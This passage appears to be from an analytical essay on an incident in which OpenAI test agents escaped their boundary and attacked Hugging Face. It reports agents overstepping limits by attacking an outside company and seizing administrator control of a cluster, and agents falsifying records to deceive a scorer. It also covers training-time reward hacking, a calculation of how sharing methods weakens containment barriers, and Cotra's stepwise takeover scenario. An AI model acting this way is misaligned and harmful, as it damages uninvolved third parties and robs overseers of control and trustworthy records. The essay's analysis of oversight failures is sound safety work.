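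Cooperation also makes barriers much weaker. Suppose there are three barriers, and each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of getting past any one of them. If the agents work alone, the chance that at least one gets past all three is about one in 830,000. If any agent that passes a barrier tells the others how, the chance that somebody passes a given barrier is

1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup> ≈ 70%,

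and the chance of passing all three is 0.70³, or about one in three. The figures are invented, and copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so the real advantage would be smaller. But a company that tests its barriers against one agent at a time could badly overestimate them.

### Who was exposed to the test

OpenAI had tried to define where its agents would operate, much as the designers of a driverless car do. The boundary failed, and the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and had to investigate at its own expense. Bailey reports that the company tried to use American AI models, but safety filters stopped the models from handling the attack code, so it used a Chinese model instead.

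The case also shows that OpenAI could have learned little from an accident rate beforehand. The 700 agents that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of those that OpenAI started. But of the 533 that were in contact with each other while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. An agent's behaviour depended so heavily on whether it had been in contact with the others that thousands of tests in which isolated agents did nothing wrong would have been poor evidence of what they would do together.

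In one respect, the tests exaggerate the danger to the public. After the intrusion, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. However, the company was measuring its own products, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't running with that setup.

### What the investigations could establish

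The outside researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six, as the company invited them back twice when they asked for more data. They worked with about 1,300 records of individual agents' activity, including unedited reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main communication channel. OpenAI did not pay them a fee but let them use its models for free for the analysis.

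Had the inquiry ended after two days, as planned, it would have missed one of its most worrying findings. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the team discovered only on its second-to-last day how hard the agents had worked to falsify records of their own actions. The agents did this mainly to deceive the scorer. About 7% of the records contained at least one false entry, and the ones the researchers found were small, obvious trials.

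OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers. One, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour, came from OpenAI. The questions were useful, but these matters were outside the scope:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
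- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked
- what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster

The researchers also couldn't run the main model again, so they could describe what the agents did but not test what would have changed it. There was far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught it making errors and admit that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Their main findings are still believable, because they checked many passages themselves and OpenAI's separate account agrees on the essentials, but their finer classifications of motive deserve less trust.

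OpenAI's account is the only one of how the behaviour began. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high reward. Similar attempts became more common as training went on. OpenAI is rightly cautious, saying only that rewarding these attempts may have contributed to the intrusion.

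Since the intrusion, OpenAI has put more barriers between test agents and the internet, and it now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If staff receive one of the most serious alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company also shut down the research model and paused some training. It is teaching newer models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

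The barriers and the pause rule, like Railway's delay, are the changes most likely to last. The repairs in early July failed because staff closed the routes they knew about without finding out why agents kept looking for new ones.

### Four readings of the same events

| Reading | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar infrastructure error | How the agents got out, and why OpenAI took a week to notice | Why they wanted to get out, and why they tried again after the repairs |
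| A tool doing what it was told | Why the agents were hacking, and why they were so persistent | Why they attacked a company outside the exercise, by methods their instructions ruled out |
| A warning shot | Why security and training both need attention, at other companies as well | Why the warnings in May and June had so little effect |
| A step towards loss of control | The scale, the cooperation and the falsified records | Why the agents made so little effort to hide from people, and why some refused |

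One commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't simply disconnected the internet, which would have prevented this intrusion. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* urges journalists and researchers to investigate the organisational failures behind it. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Most customers also want agents that can use the internet, so disconnecting them isn't an option outside a laboratory.

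The idea that the agents only followed orders, which Ferguson's hammer comparison supports, became popular online. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a social media user who wrote that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". OpenAI did tell its agents to hack, so this case fits Ferguson's view better than the Australian one does. But OpenAI told them to attack a particular program in a particular way, and said that other methods would fail. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt. Unless the prompt contains something very surprising, it explains why the agents started hacking but not why they hacked Hugging Face.

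This reading is more persuasive as a complaint about language. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the groups of agents as three successive "AI civilisations". Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, criticised such human terms and said they had won him enormous visibility. She has a point, because "civilisation" suggests much more than the evidence supports. But the 70,000 messages exist whatever the groups are called. Platformer's reply is that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and the evidence here supports both the responsibility and the incomplete control.

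OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The phrase covers the failures of both security and training, and there is some reason to extend it to other companies. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* cites a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. But the phrase is also convenient for OpenAI, because it implies that nobody was hit, although Hugging Face was. It also makes July sound like the first warning, although OpenAI's staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May.

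Cotra goes further. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the intrusion "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In six months, the known cases went from single agents cheating on a test to hundreds cooperating for days and falsifying records.
2. Another change of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden group of copies inside an AI company and keep it running.
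3. The group could recruit newer and more capable models, and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
4. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could come to control how it built future models.
5. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the group could seize power.

The facts support the first step well, and the second is less far-fetched than it sounds because the agents had administrator control over part of OpenAI's own systems. But the agents were trying to pass a test. They rarely tried to deceive people, got in each other's way and showed no sign of wanting lasting control. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but replies that they easily could have been if they had been trying to fool human investigators. That is possible, but it is a claim about agents with a different aim from the ones in July.

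Her "50%" is also easy to misread as a probability. If each of the four remaining steps had an even chance of following the one before, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Nobody knows the real figures, and each success might make the next easier. In August she also thought agents would probably be able to set up such a hidden group within six months, by the end of February 2027.

Of the four readings, "warning shot" fits the most facts, as long as it isn't used to excuse OpenAI for missing the earlier warnings. The infrastructure reading best explains how to prevent an exact repeat. Only Cotra's reading gives enough weight to the cooperation between agents, but the intrusion supports her first step much more strongly than her last.

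### Verdicts on the four car conclusions

People are to blame for the Hugging Face intrusion, as they are for most car crashes. OpenAI didn't use monitoring it already had, connected the tests to a service with internet access, and resumed them before it understood what its agents had been doing. Hugging Face had flaws in its software and some of its users had been careless with their login details, but neither the company nor its users chose to run the tests. OpenAI as a company is mainly to blame, because no single employee made all of those decisions.

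The case doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. The known damage was modest, but that was partly luck, since many of the agents stopped for reasons nobody has identified. Hugging Face, unlike most road users, got nothing in return for the risk. It had no say in the test and didn't know about it. Testing models for hacking skill is worthwhile, but OpenAI could have done it with much less risk to others.

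The intrusion also does not show that existing law is enough. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack, so the federal hacking law comes closer to covering this case than one that began with an ordinary request for statistics. But there is no evidence that anyone at the company meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. According to Bailey, none of the laws on advanced AI in California, Illinois or New York would have required a report. The FTC's investigation and the lawsuit in California may still show that older laws can deal with such a case, but they have not done so yet.

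The claim that safety comes with experience is partly right here. Investigators learned a lot within two months, and OpenAI made changes that should prevent a close repeat. But the company had three earlier chances to learn from its agents, between May and early July, and did too little each time. It changed its approach only after another company was attacked and said so publicly.
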